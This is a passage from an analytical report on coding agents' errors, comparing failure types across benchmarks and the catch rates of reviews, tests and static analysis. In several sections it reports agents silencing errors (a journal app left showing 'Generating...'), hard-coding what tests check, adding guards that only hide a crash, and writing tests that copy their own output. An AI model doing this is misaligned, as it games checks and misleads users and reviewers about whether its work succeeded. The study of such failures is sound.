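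Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five agents and app-building tools in 2025, recorded hundreds of failures, and grouped them into nine patterns. These include mismatches with business logic, mismanaged data, repeated code, security vulnerabilities and poor error handling. In an example of a business logic mismatch, a shop wants 10% off any order over $40, but the agent takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. The code runs and the discount looks plausible, as in the "take 20 off" example.

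The researchers also found that agents repeatedly suppressed errors. In one journal app, a request for an AI summary failed. The agent's code caught the failure and logged it in a console that ordinary users never open, while the screen kept showing "Generating...". Suppressing errors changes the mix of visible errors even when the agent's understanding of the task hasn't changed, because a failure that would once have stopped the program now leaves it running. Columbia DAPLab gives no count for each pattern, so we can't tell from its list how common any of them is.

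Other researchers have counted, and their results differ enormously. *SWE-EVO* (2025) gives agents the release notes of a new software version and asks them to write the changes. *SWE-Compass* (2025) examines 600 failed runs from each of three models. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) covers 287 failed runs in which a simulated user reveals requirements in the course of a conversation, and *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) uses long tasks with detailed written requirements. Here is the label in each that comes closest to misread intent:

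| Study | Model | Label | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-EVO* | GPT-5 | Instruction following | Over 60% |
| *SWE-Compass* | Three models | Requirement misinterpretation | 30–34% |
| *SWE-INTERACT* | All models tested | Misinterpretation or bad assumption | About 14% of labels |
| *SWE-Bench Pro* | GPT-5 | Instruction following | About 1% |

GPT-5 appears at both extremes and ran in the same software, SWE-agent, both times, so part of the difference must come from the requests. Release notes are terse and leave much to interpretation, whereas the *SWE-Bench Pro* tasks specify the requirements and even the names of the functions that the tests will call, which gives an agent fewer chances to misread intent.

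The labels differ as well. *SWE-Bench Pro* defines a "wrong solution" as any syntactically valid patch that is incorrect, incomplete or beside the point, so the label can cover both misreadings and omissions. The AI judge that assigned the labels used the separate edge-case label for only six of 2,143 submitted failures from six models. Missing cases are unlikely to be that rare, since they were among the more common functional errors in Tufano and colleagues' collection. *SWE-EVO* used a smaller version of GPT-5 as the judge, and nobody has yet compared its labels with human ones.

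Omissions show up more consistently. Forgotten requirements make up about a third of the labels in *SWE-INTERACT*, and incomplete solutions and unwanted side effects together make up 29–42% of failures in *SWE-Compass*. *CrossSWE* (2026), a manual analysis of tasks that span several repositories, puts incomplete implementation at 25–29% for Claude, DeepSeek and GLM. The most common failure there was inconsistency between repositories, which includes code that doesn't compile or build, so obvious errors evidently return when the task is large enough.

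None of these studies supports the claim that wrong assumptions are the most common error. None has a separate label for them. *SWE-INTERACT* groups them with misinterpretations, and the two together are less than half as common as forgotten requirements. An agent might forget a requirement because it assumed something false, but the labels do not record that.

All these analyses start from runs that failed a test, so they leave out errors in patches that passed. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites a study of maintainers who would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu themselves studied superfluous code in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They removed each block of changed lines in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

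On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the project developers' own patches. Agents had the higher share under a stricter check that also covered the code's behaviour, but that check used the developer's patch as part of its standard, which favours developers.

Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or hiding an error on inputs close to those in the tests. Some of these changes may be defects that the tests missed, and others may be sensible handling of untested cases. Superfluous code was rare among the human faults that Duraes and colleagues classified, so it would be a notable change if agents' superfluous code were often faulty. Goel and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether it is, because the requester may have wanted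 a block that the tests don't need.

### Weaker and stronger models under one classification

A change in the mix shows up clearly only when researchers give different models the same tasks and classify the errors in the same way. The simplest such result comes from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), where models had to add formal statements to programs so that a verifier could prove the programs correct. Syntax errors, including type errors, accounted for 27% of the outcomes with GPT-4 and 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. These are percentages of all attempts, including successful ones, so syntax errors became less frequent and not just a smaller share of the errors. The task is narrow, though, and very different from ordinary work on a repository.

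*SWE-Bench Pro* has the more relevant tasks and a messier result. Here are the failures in which the agent submitted a patch, for Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models at the time, and the older and weaker GPT-4o:

| Label | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 257 (45.2%) | 257 (50.3%) |
| Syntax error | 209 (36.7%) | 160 (31.3%) |
| Incorrect file | 64 (11.2%) | 25 (4.9%) |
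| Instruction following | 35 (6.2%) | 14 (2.7%) |
| Edge case | 0 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Other | 4 (0.7%) | 51 (10.0%) |

Wrong solutions make up a larger share of the stronger model's failures, as Karpathy's account would suggest, but both models produced the same number of them. The share rose because the stronger model made fewer of the other recognisable errors. The stronger model resembles the invented author with 35 defects, who had improved only at avoiding local faults.

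Equal counts may not mean equal failure rates, because we don't know how many attempts each model made. GPT-4o has 789 failures, including those with no submitted patch, on a public set of 731 tasks, so some tasks must have been counted more than once. The other models don't show a steady progression either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more syntax errors than wrong solutions, and most of GPT-5's failures ended without a submitted patch because, according to the judge, the model misused its tools. Syntax errors still made up almost a third of Opus 4.1's failures with a submitted patch in September 2025, a few months before Karpathy described such errors as a thing of the past.

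The *SWE-EVO* results for GPT models only partly support the claim that errors have shifted from broken syntax to wrong ideas. GPT-5 rarely failed because of syntax or tools, and its smaller versions did so more often, which fits the claim. But the older models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 stood out for getting stuck in loops and giving up early, so the change between generations was partly from unfinished work to misread instructions. GPT-5 had only about 38 failures to classify, so each one changes its percentages by two to three points.

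Two further studies sort failures by how far the agent got. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI judge recorded the first step that went wrong in each failed run. With the 30-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-3, the agent never found the right file in more than half of the failed runs. In most of the failed runs with the 550-billion-parameter version, it found the right lines but wrote the wrong patch.

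*Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports much the same. Five capable models failed most often in the quality of the edit, at 61–68%, while the small Qwen3-8B failed most often in searching for the code. But on a second benchmark, with repositories in several programming languages, search became the main failure for every model except GPT-5. The mix depends on the task's difficulty as well as the model.

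Recording only the earliest failure also produces a shift by itself. Suppose an agent fails to find the right file with probability $a$, and writes a wrong patch with probability $b$ when it does find it. The share of failures that are wrong patches is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,b}{a + (1-a)\,b}$$

If a weak agent misses the file in 40 of 100 tasks ($a = 0.4$) and writes a wrong patch in half of the other 60 ($b = 0.5$), wrong patches are 30 of its 70 failures, or 43%. A stronger agent with $a = 0.1$ and the same $b$ misses the file in 10 tasks and writes a wrong patch in 45, so wrong patches are 82% of its failures. The stronger agent writes 50% more wrong patches because it finds the file more often, even though it is no worse at writing patches.

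*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) describes this effect in real data. Its tasks run over several rounds, and the user adds, corrects and sometimes contradicts requirements along the way. Weaker agents mostly missed requirements, middling ones also failed to update code after the user changed a requirement, and the strongest broke working code while adding to it. But the weaker agents usually failed before reaching the rounds where the other kinds of error become possible. According to *EvoCode-Bench*, their mix of failures is therefore partly a truncated version of the stronger agents' mix.

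### Whether the number of errors has changed too

The evidence for the first half of Karpathy's claim is reasonably good. In studies that compare models on the same tasks, stronger models usually fail a smaller share of their attempts because of syntax errors, tool errors or not finding the right code. A larger share of their failures are complete patches that do the wrong thing. The size of this shift is uncertain because it varies with the tasks, the labels and the judge. Part of it also comes from agents correcting the errors they can see before anyone classifies their work. The second half of the claim, about wrong assumptions, is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. There is better evidence that omissions are the most common specific error in agents' failed runs.

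Whether the subtler errors have also become more numerous is a separate question, and the best recent indication is the total number of failures. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models the same 5,600 requests, arranged in chains of 20 so that each request built on the agent's earlier code. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 33.8% of the requests, Opus 5 failed 19.2% and Opus 5.5 failed 16.0%. Failures fell by slightly more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, so a class of error would have had to more than double its share of failures to become more frequent per request. That is impossible for a class that already made up half of Opus 4.8's failures.

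This reasoning applies only to errors that the hidden tests detect, and to a fixed amount of work. Tests are worst at catching subtle defects, so these could have declined more slowly than the failures that Cuadron and Gupta counted. The amount of work given to agents has also grown. Karpathy went from giving agents about a fifth of his programming to about four fifths. A programmer who makes that change while the agent's error rate halves will still encounter twice as many of its errors.

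## Detection rates by defect type in code written by people

The catch rates in the escape formula so far have been invented. To measure real ones, researchers must try several checks on the same programs, whose defects they already know. The most influential experiment of this kind is about forty years old, and later work still uses its figures.

### Code reading against testing

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985, published in a journal in 1987), Basili and Selby had 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers look for faults in four small programs. The professionals worked on satellite software for NASA and a contractor. The programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a publications database. The longest had 365 lines, and together they contained 34 faults. Most were mistakes the original programmers had made,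 and the experimenters planted some of the others. The planted faults may have raised the detection rates a little, since *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) warns that artificial bugs are relatively easy to spot.

Each person used three techniques, each on a different program written by someone else. In code reading, they worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they used the specification to choose inputs, without seeing the code. In structural testing, they used the code to choose inputs, aiming to run every statement, and received the specification only afterwards, to judge the outputs.

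The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading was fastest, at 3.3 faults an hour against about 1.8 for either kind of testing. The professionals had expected functional testing to work best. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse, while in the other group the three techniques did not differ measurably. Basili and Selby also cite two earlier experiments that used other reading methods and found reading no better than functional testing.

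The results by fault class are more useful here than the overall ranking. The table shows the average share of faults in each class that people found. The first two rows and the last six classify the same 34 faults in two different ways. The final column shows the "difficulty" of inspection for each type, as listed in Wagner's *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006).

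| Class | Faults | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing | Wagner's difficulty of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 10 | 56% | 61% | 39% | – |
| Commission (wrong code) | 24 | 54% | 54% | 44% | – |
| Initialisation | 2 | 65% | 75% | 46% | 35.4 |
| Control | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% | 57.2 |
| Data | 3 | 21% | 28% | 27% | 79.3 |
| Computation | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% | 29.1 |
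| Interface | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% | 53.3 |
| Cosmetic | 1 | 17% | 8% | 8% | 83.3 |

Several of the omissions were missing cases. For example, the plotting routine ignored points with negative y-values, and the database did not check whether two records had the same key. Structural testers found significantly fewer omissions than the others, and 44% of them found none in their program. Someone who chooses inputs by looking at the code has no reason to try a negative value if none appears in the code. Running every statement doesn't help, because missing code can't be run. The two groups of testers ran 97% of the statements on average, and their coverage did not correlate with the number of faults they found.

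Interface faults are the closest match to wrong assumptions. Basili and Selby use the term for code that "makes assumptions about entities outside the module's local environment", such as a routine that assumes another routine has filled an array with blanks. The `latest_order` function, which assumes that its list arrives sorted, would fit. Reading found significantly more of these faults than either kind of testing. However, six of the 13 interface faults were in the program for handling lists, and four of those six appeared when a list had exactly one element. A reader who worked out how that program marked the end of a list could probably find all four, so reading's 47% detection rate may partly reflect one insight that exposed several faults.

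Functional testing was significantly better at detecting control faults, where the program takes the wrong path for some input. A wrong path often produces a visibly wrong result when the program runs, while someone reading the code has to follow the conditions in their head.

The experimenters also recorded every input, so they could separate faults the tests didn't trigger from faults the testers didn't notice. The tests triggered 68% of the faults, but the testers reported only about 70% of those, even though the faults were visible in the program's output and the testers had the specification. The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults in a program, when they had found about half. Readers' estimates correlated fairly closely with their actual results (0.79), but functional testers' estimates did not correlate with theirs.

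### What Wagner's figures measure

Wagner estimates difficulty, the probability that a technique misses a fault, by subtracting the percentage of faults found from 100%. Inspection has a difficulty of 29.1% for computation faults and 83.3% for cosmetic faults, so it finds about 71% and 17% of them, respectively.

The survey covers 68 papers, but all its figures by defect type come from Basili and Selby, the only study Wagner knew of that reported them. The cosmetic figure is based on a single spelling mistake in an error message, and the initialisation figure on two faults. The figures are also for one person reading code alone with a particular method, not for a team inspection. Wagner warns against generalising from them.

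The survey pools many studies of overall effectiveness. Inspections found 34% of defects on average and tests found 50%, but individual results ranged from 8.5% to 92.7% for inspections and from 7.2% to 89% for tests, so the averages are of little use for predicting a particular team's results.

### Static analysis against tests and review

Basili and Selby did not include static analysis. In *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests*, Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues (2005) ran three Java analysers on five projects. Four were systems at the telecommunications company O2 Germany, including an online shop and a mobile payment service, and the fifth was a text editor written by students. The researchers also tested all five projects, but only one, of about 3,000 lines, had a review. Three developers, including the code's author, reviewed it.

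| Effect of the defect | Found by tools | Found by review | Found by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Logical failure, such as a wrong result | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Poor error handling | 40 | 0 | 7 |
| Poor program structure | 32 | 14 | 0 |
| Code harder to maintain | 501 | 112 | 0 |

The tools found by far the most defects overall, but only 12 of the 63 in the two most serious categories. The review found 26 of those 63, even though it covered only one small project. These totals include only defects that at least one of the three checks found, so the true catch rates are lower if all three missed any.

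The tests and the tools found no defects in common. Almost half of the tests' 32 findings were missing input checks, for either out-of-range values or special characters. The eight crash defects that the tools found were database connections that the program never closed. A test would expose these only under heavy use, but an analyser can find them without triggering them. By contrast, the review found every type of defect that the tools found in the same project, though the reviewers noticed only one unused variable and the tools found seven.

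Only 654 of the tools' 1,931 warnings were correct. One tool, QJ Pro, gave 689 false warnings about ignored return values, while another, FindBugs, gave four warnings of that type, all correct.

In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three popular static analysers on 594 bugs that developers had already found and fixed in 15 Java projects. Together the tools detected 27, or 4.5%. An earlier study reported 50% to 95%, but it counted a bug as found whenever a tool gave any warning on a line that the fix changed. Since one tool flagged up to 57% of all lines, many of those matches were probably accidental.

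Habib and Pradel instead checked by hand whether each warning described the bug. In one case, a multiplication function did not check the size of its argument. A tool flagged the function, but only for a missing `@Override` annotation, so the warning did not count. In another case, a function accepted a time zone but used the default one. The tool warned that the code ignored an argument, which was the bug.

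They also examined 20 of the missed bugs and judged 14 to be specific to the application. The reasons they list include forgotten special cases and behaviour that might have been intended. The 4.5% leaves out mistakes that developers found with an analyser and corrected before saving the change to the project, so it is not a catch rate for all the defects that programmers write. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that results on these tools conflict and depend on the choice of bugs and method.

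Static analysis does better in records from working teams. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, analysed 35 projects at three organisations whose developers logged their hours and every defect they removed. The main analysis steps removed between 10% and 38% of the defects estimated to be present when they ran. The highest figure came from an analyser that ran after people had reviewed and tested the code. But Nichols did not record how serious the defects were, and Wagner and colleagues' results suggest that many of the problems static analysis finds concern maintenance.

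### What reviewers find

Reviewers mostly report maintenance problems too. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at an engineering software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% concerned evolvability, or how easily people can understand and change the code. Typical examples are uninformative names and misplaced functions. Only about 20% of the company's findings and 13% of the students' were functional defects, which could make the program fail. The rest were false alarms. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, a later study of over 1,400 changes made during review, found the same 75 to 25 ratio of maintenance changes to functional ones.

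These are shares of what reviewers found, not catch rates. A review in which a quarter of the comments concern functional defects might have caught nearly all of the functional defects in the code or very few. The developers had also tested their code before the reviews, so they had already removed some functional defects. Even so, the ratio is a reason not to judge a review by its number of comments, because a reviewer can write twenty useful remarks on a pull request without noticing that it does the wrong thing.

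*Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), from It Will Never Work in Theory, summarises work by Mehrpour and LaToza, who rewrote human reviewers' findings as rules. They concluded that static analysis might detect as many as three quarters of defects, far more than current tools do. But someone had to find each problem before anyone could write a rule for it. If most of the findings concerned maintenance, as they did in Mäntylä and Lassenius's reviews, the estimate is also weaker evidence than it seems about detecting defects that produce wrong results.

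### Review speed

Nichols's data seem to show that slow reading pays. At one organisation, which made avionics software, developers' reviews of their own code covered 709 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects present, while inspections by colleagues covered 214 lines an hour and found 68%. The other two organisations make the comparison less simple:

| Organisation | Personal review: lines per hour | Defects found | Peer inspection: lines per hour | Defects found |
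|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 709 | 14% | 214 | 68% |
| Business intelligence | 332 | 25% | 64 | 65% |
| Design automation | 126 | 24% | 161 | 37% |

Peer inspection found more than personal review at all three organisations, even at the one where it was faster. A colleague does not share all of the author's assumptions, which could matter as much as speed. The 14% at the avionics organisation came from a static analyser rather than from reading. Developers ran the tool around the time of their personal review, and Nichols puts the review's yield without it at zero.

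Common sense still suggests that a reviewer who reads fast enough will miss defects, and some practitioners recommend inspecting documents at about 300 words an hour. According to Wagner's survey, however, researchers did not understand the effect of departing from the recommended speed well. Nichols's figures don't establish it either, so they can't be used to predict how many more defects will escape if reviewers speed up to handle the extra code that agents produce.

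### Which faults persist into released software

In *Persistent Software Errors* (1981), Robert Glass studied problem reports from large projects to see which errors survived until late in development or into use. The most common kind was omitted logic, where the code was less complex than the problem required. This is consistent with Duraes and colleagues' later finding that omissions made up 64% of faults discovered after release.

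Basili and Selby's rates allow a rough test of whether omissions make up 64% of released faults because programmers make more of them or because checks miss more of them. Functional testers missed 39% of omissions and 46.5% of other faults, so omissions would have to make up about 68% of all faults before testing to make up 64% afterwards. With structural testing, which is worse at finding omissions, they would have to start at about 62%. Testing barely changes their share in either case, which suggests that omissions make up most released faults mainly because programmers make so many of them.

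That conclusion depends on the fact that every tester in the experiment eventually had a complete specification. The plotting routine's specification explicitly mentioned negative integers, so testers had good reason to try them. In a real project, the specification often leaves out the same case as the code, and testers may then miss far more omissions than they did in the experiment.

### Applying the rates to coding agents

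The specification is also the biggest obstacle to applying these rates to agents' work. Basili and Selby excluded faults in requirements and specifications, so their experiment contains nothing like the shop's "take 20 off". An agent often works from a few sentences, and a reviewer may have little more. Readers in the experiment found 56% of omissions, and that rate is therefore probably too high for someone who has only a short request and a diff.

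The conditions also made faults easier to find because people spent an average of 3.3 hours on each small program, enough time to read all of the relevant code. By contrast, a reviewer of an agent's change may never open some of the files it depends on. The programs were in Fortran and a teaching language called Simpl-T. The mix of faults would be different in modern languages, where standard lists keep track of the last element for the programmer.

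In the review that Wagner and colleagues studied, the code's author attended and could explain why it was written that way. Reviewers can also question an agent, but none of these studies tested whether its answers would reveal the assumptions it had made.

The reasons some checks catch more than others carry over to code written by agents better than the detection rates do. Choosing test inputs by reading the code is a poor way to find missing code, whether a person or an agent wrote the program. An agent that reads its own function and writes tests until every line has run is working much like the structural testers, so its high coverage should be trusted as little as theirs.

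A change in the mix of faults also changes how much each check finds. Suppose half of an author's faults are computation faults and half are interface faults. At Basili and Selby's rates, code reading would find 59% of them and functional testing 47%. If interface faults grew to 80% of the total, reading would find 52% and functional testing 37%. Testing's rate falls further than reading's, so a team whose agents' errors were shifting towards wrong assumptions about other parts of the code would have more reason to keep people reading the code.

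## Agent-written changes that pass tests and static analysis but are wrong

Basili and Selby could calculate catch rates because they had a list of the faults in their four programs. Researchers have no such list for the thousands of patches that coding agents write on benchmarks, so they usually take patches that automatic checks accepted, examine them again by a stricter method, and classify what was wrong. The stricter method may be a maintainer's judgement, a larger set of tests, or a comparison with the developers' own fix.

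These studies measure how often an accepted change is wrong, which differs from how often the checks miss a wrong change. If a share $p$ of an agent's changes is wrong, and the tests catch a share $d$ of those and reject no correct ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If 80% of the agent's changes are wrong ($p = 0.8$) and the tests catch 90% of those ($d = 0.9$), 29% of the accepted changes are wrong. If only 20% are wrong ($p = 0.2$), the share of accepted changes that are wrong falls to 11%, even if the tests catch only half of the wrong ones ($d = 0.5$). A low share of wrong changes among the accepted ones can therefore mean that the agent makes few wrong changes, that the tests catch most of them, or both.

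### What maintainers would merge

In the maintainer study that Goel and colleagues cite, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, using the standard that real projects apply. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests reject good work. Those 31 covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed pull request for only one task.

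The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate to expect from such a review and divided each model's rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The models' adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

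Much of the gap comes from poor code quality rather than wrong behaviour. The maintainers could reject a change because it failed to solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance verbose or at odds with the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons describe defects. The mix of reasons differed by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

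The models could not respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would, and the researchers do not claim that agents cannot produce mergeable code. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Merge rates may have improved more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but among models that led the field when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

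### What stronger tests reject

A benchmark built from real pull requests inherits the developers' tests, which they wrote to confirm one particular fix, not to distinguish every right solution from every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) strengthened these tests in two steps. First, a language model wrote extra tests, and the researchers traced which lines of code were connected to the fix so that the tests would run them. Then a model wrote plausible but wrong fixes that still passed the tests, and new tests to reject them.

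The model's first extra tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Making the tests run more of the relevant lines raised the number of tasks only to 198, while adding tests aimed at plausible wrong fixes raised it to 251. These results agree with Basili and Selby's finding that running every statement is a poor way to find faults.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.78%) that the 30 leading agents had got past the original tests. Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand:

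| Kind of error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Logic error | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Type mismatch | 7 |
| Boundary case | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

Incomplete fixes and boundary cases are mostly what this reference calls missing cases. "Logic error" is a much vaguer label. One example in that class comes from Django's administration pages, where a "Save as new" button makes a copy of a record. The button should appear for anyone with permission to add records, but it depended on permission to change them. Reduced to the permissions, the two fixes were:

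```python
has_add_permission and has_change_permission   # the agent
has_add_permission                             # Django's developers
```

The agent added the right condition but kept the wrong one. No original test used an account that could add records but not change them, so the patch passed. This error could equally well count as misread intent.

Some of the rejections are debatable. In another Django task, 25 patches passed a database password to an external program without first converting it to text, which fails if someone has stored the password as a number. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the request was only for a new way of passing the password. They also found that their new tests were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them. If the tests for those 53 tasks are not strengthened at all, 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, are rejected.

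Their results, unlike those of most similar studies, can also be used to estimate how the original tests' catch rate changes as models improve. The table covers models run in the same kind of basic agent, which works only through the command line. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and count every task that fails the stronger tests as wrong.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed stronger tests | Wrong but passed originally | Share of wrong results caught by original tests |
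|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 6.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 16.4% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 56.8% | 15.0% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 45.8% | 19.0% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 54.4% | 16.2% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.4% | 61% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, wrong results roughly halved, from 83 to 43 per 100 tasks, but the number that passed the original tests more than doubled. Under the escape formula, an author can make fewer errors while more of them escape. Part of the reason here is that GPT-4o failed most tasks so plainly that it never reached the subtle part.

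Escapes fell among the more recent models, from 19.0 to 16.2 per 100 tasks between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and from 16.4 to 15.0 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, while the catch rate barely changed. These models seem to have reduced hidden errors almost as fast as visible ones. However, the scores end in December 2025, and the stronger tests surely miss some errors too.

### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

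Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that some errors escaped because nobody ran the tests that would have caught them. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all of the projects' tests on 877 passing patches from three agents, 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

They then had a model try to write tests on which an agent's patch and the developers' fix would behave differently, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a defect, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 22 wrong ones, 11 had broken something that used to work, six fixed only part of the problem, three contained a harmful change unrelated to the request, and two had plain coding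 errors.

Wang and colleagues examined agent patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix, and traced the difference to something extra in the agent's patch in 21 cases and to something missing in only four. Yu and colleagues' sample contained many incomplete fixes. But Yu and colleagues classified patches they had judged wrong, while Wang and colleagues also counted harmless differences. In 13 of Wang and colleagues' 21 cases, the extra code explicitly handled additional situations, which might make the code safer or might violate what the user wanted.

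Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, assuming that wrong patches are spread evenly among those that behave differently. A smaller audit of a newer system found a similar rate. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must pass a compile check and a set of target tests before it runs a project's full test suite. The researchers examined 100 of its passing patches, 25 from each of four benchmarks in Python and Java. Two of them judged 78 patches correct and 12 overfitted to the tests, and could not decide about the other 10. The overfitted patches, for example, hard-coded the behaviour that a test checked for or repaired only the branch that the tests ran.

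Between about a tenth and a fifth of passing patches on these benchmarks were therefore wrong, depending on how the researchers treated doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues could not classify two thirds of the patches as right or wrong, even though they had the request, the repository, the developers' fix and a test that showed the difference. An ordinary reviewer of an agent's pull request has no developers' fix to compare it with.

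### Patches that remove only the symptom

Security vulnerability reports often include an input that crashes the program. This input makes a convenient test, since a patch passes if the crash stops. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliable this test is by giving 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities to repair in C and C++ programs. After each repair, the study tried related inputs that had also crashed the original program, compared the output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's tests.

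On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the reported crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. The crash test also showed little of the improvement between models. Running in the same agent software, GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the crashes and solved 42.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 98.1% and solved 58.2%. The crash test caught almost none of either model's wrong patches.

In one example from an older benchmark, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, should have packed a call's arguments into a list once there were 15. In one situation it miscounted two of them and left the arguments unpacked. The interpreter then treated another value as the list and crashed. Ruby's developers corrected the count, but the agent added a check, where the crash occurred, that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could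 still crash elsewhere. If the first argument was itself a list, mruby now treated it as the whole set of arguments and continued with the wrong data.

A local guard of this kind was the most common error, accounting for 41 of the 81 patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that stopped the reported crash but failed the stricter checks. Other patches changed the wrong part of the program, rejected valid input or deleted a feature. Buttercup, an agent built for a security competition, stopped a crash in the network analysis program nDPI by removing a block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

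Comparing the program's outputs on harmless input caught 18 Codex patches that had survived the related crash inputs and the project's own tests. Shen and colleagues read all 18 and found every one of them wrong. Of the Codex patches that passed their full procedure, 7.1% still left part of the underlying fault in place. The overall failure rates would be lower on ordinary vulnerabilities, because the researchers chose ones whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report.

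Agents also silence errors in ordinary bug fixes. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with real coordinates and the `evaluate` setting turned off. Wang and colleagues examined an agent's patch that skipped the check whenever `evaluate` was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

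### Tests that the agent writes

Agents often add tests to their changes, but these may not be independent evidence that the code works. The tests can repeat the agent's misunderstanding, as in the sale price example, and an agent that never considered an empty list won't test one. An agent can also run its code and copy the output into the test as the expected answer, so the test passes even if that output is wrong.

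The most direct evidence is an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, in which tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code found fewer faults than tests written from the task description alone. A model can also copy details into its tests from code it has seen. GPT-5 was given the developers' fix when it wrote the tests that Yu and colleagues had to correct. In one task, the fix shortened a printed value to 42 characters, which the request did not ask for, and GPT-5 wrote a test that failed anything longer. Such details were in the tests for 53 tasks, even though a separate step had asked the model to remove them.

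In those tasks the code was right, so the harm was that good alternatives failed the tests. If the code had been wrong, it would still have passed tests copied from it in the same way.

Writing the test before the code prevents this copying, but the test and the code can still share a misreading of the request. On the three Python benchmarks, Meng and colleagues' agent worked towards tests that a model had written from the problem report, while on the Java benchmark it used tests that the benchmark supplied. The share of overfitted patches was 12% in both cases (nine of 75 and three of 25). This doesn't show that the model's tests were as good as the supplied ones, because all of these patches had also passed the benchmarks' own tests, which would have removed many patches that satisfied only a mistaken test.

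### Breaking what already worked

Half of the wrong patches in Wang and colleagues' sample made the requested change but damaged something else. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured such damage over sequences of three real changes to the same project. Five agent systems, each run with two models, made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. Hidden tests checked both the new change and the earlier ones.

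The runs that start from the developers' code are the clearer measure of broken behaviour, because that code passes every earlier test and any new failure must come from the agent's latest change. Agents completed the new task in about 46% of these runs, but only 34% of runs completed it without breaking an earlier test. Roughly a quarter of the changes that did what was asked therefore broke behaviour that an earlier change had introduced. The study also found that 68% of the repositories agents had built up themselves already failed earlier tests, but that figure is a less clear measure because it includes tasks that the agents never solved.

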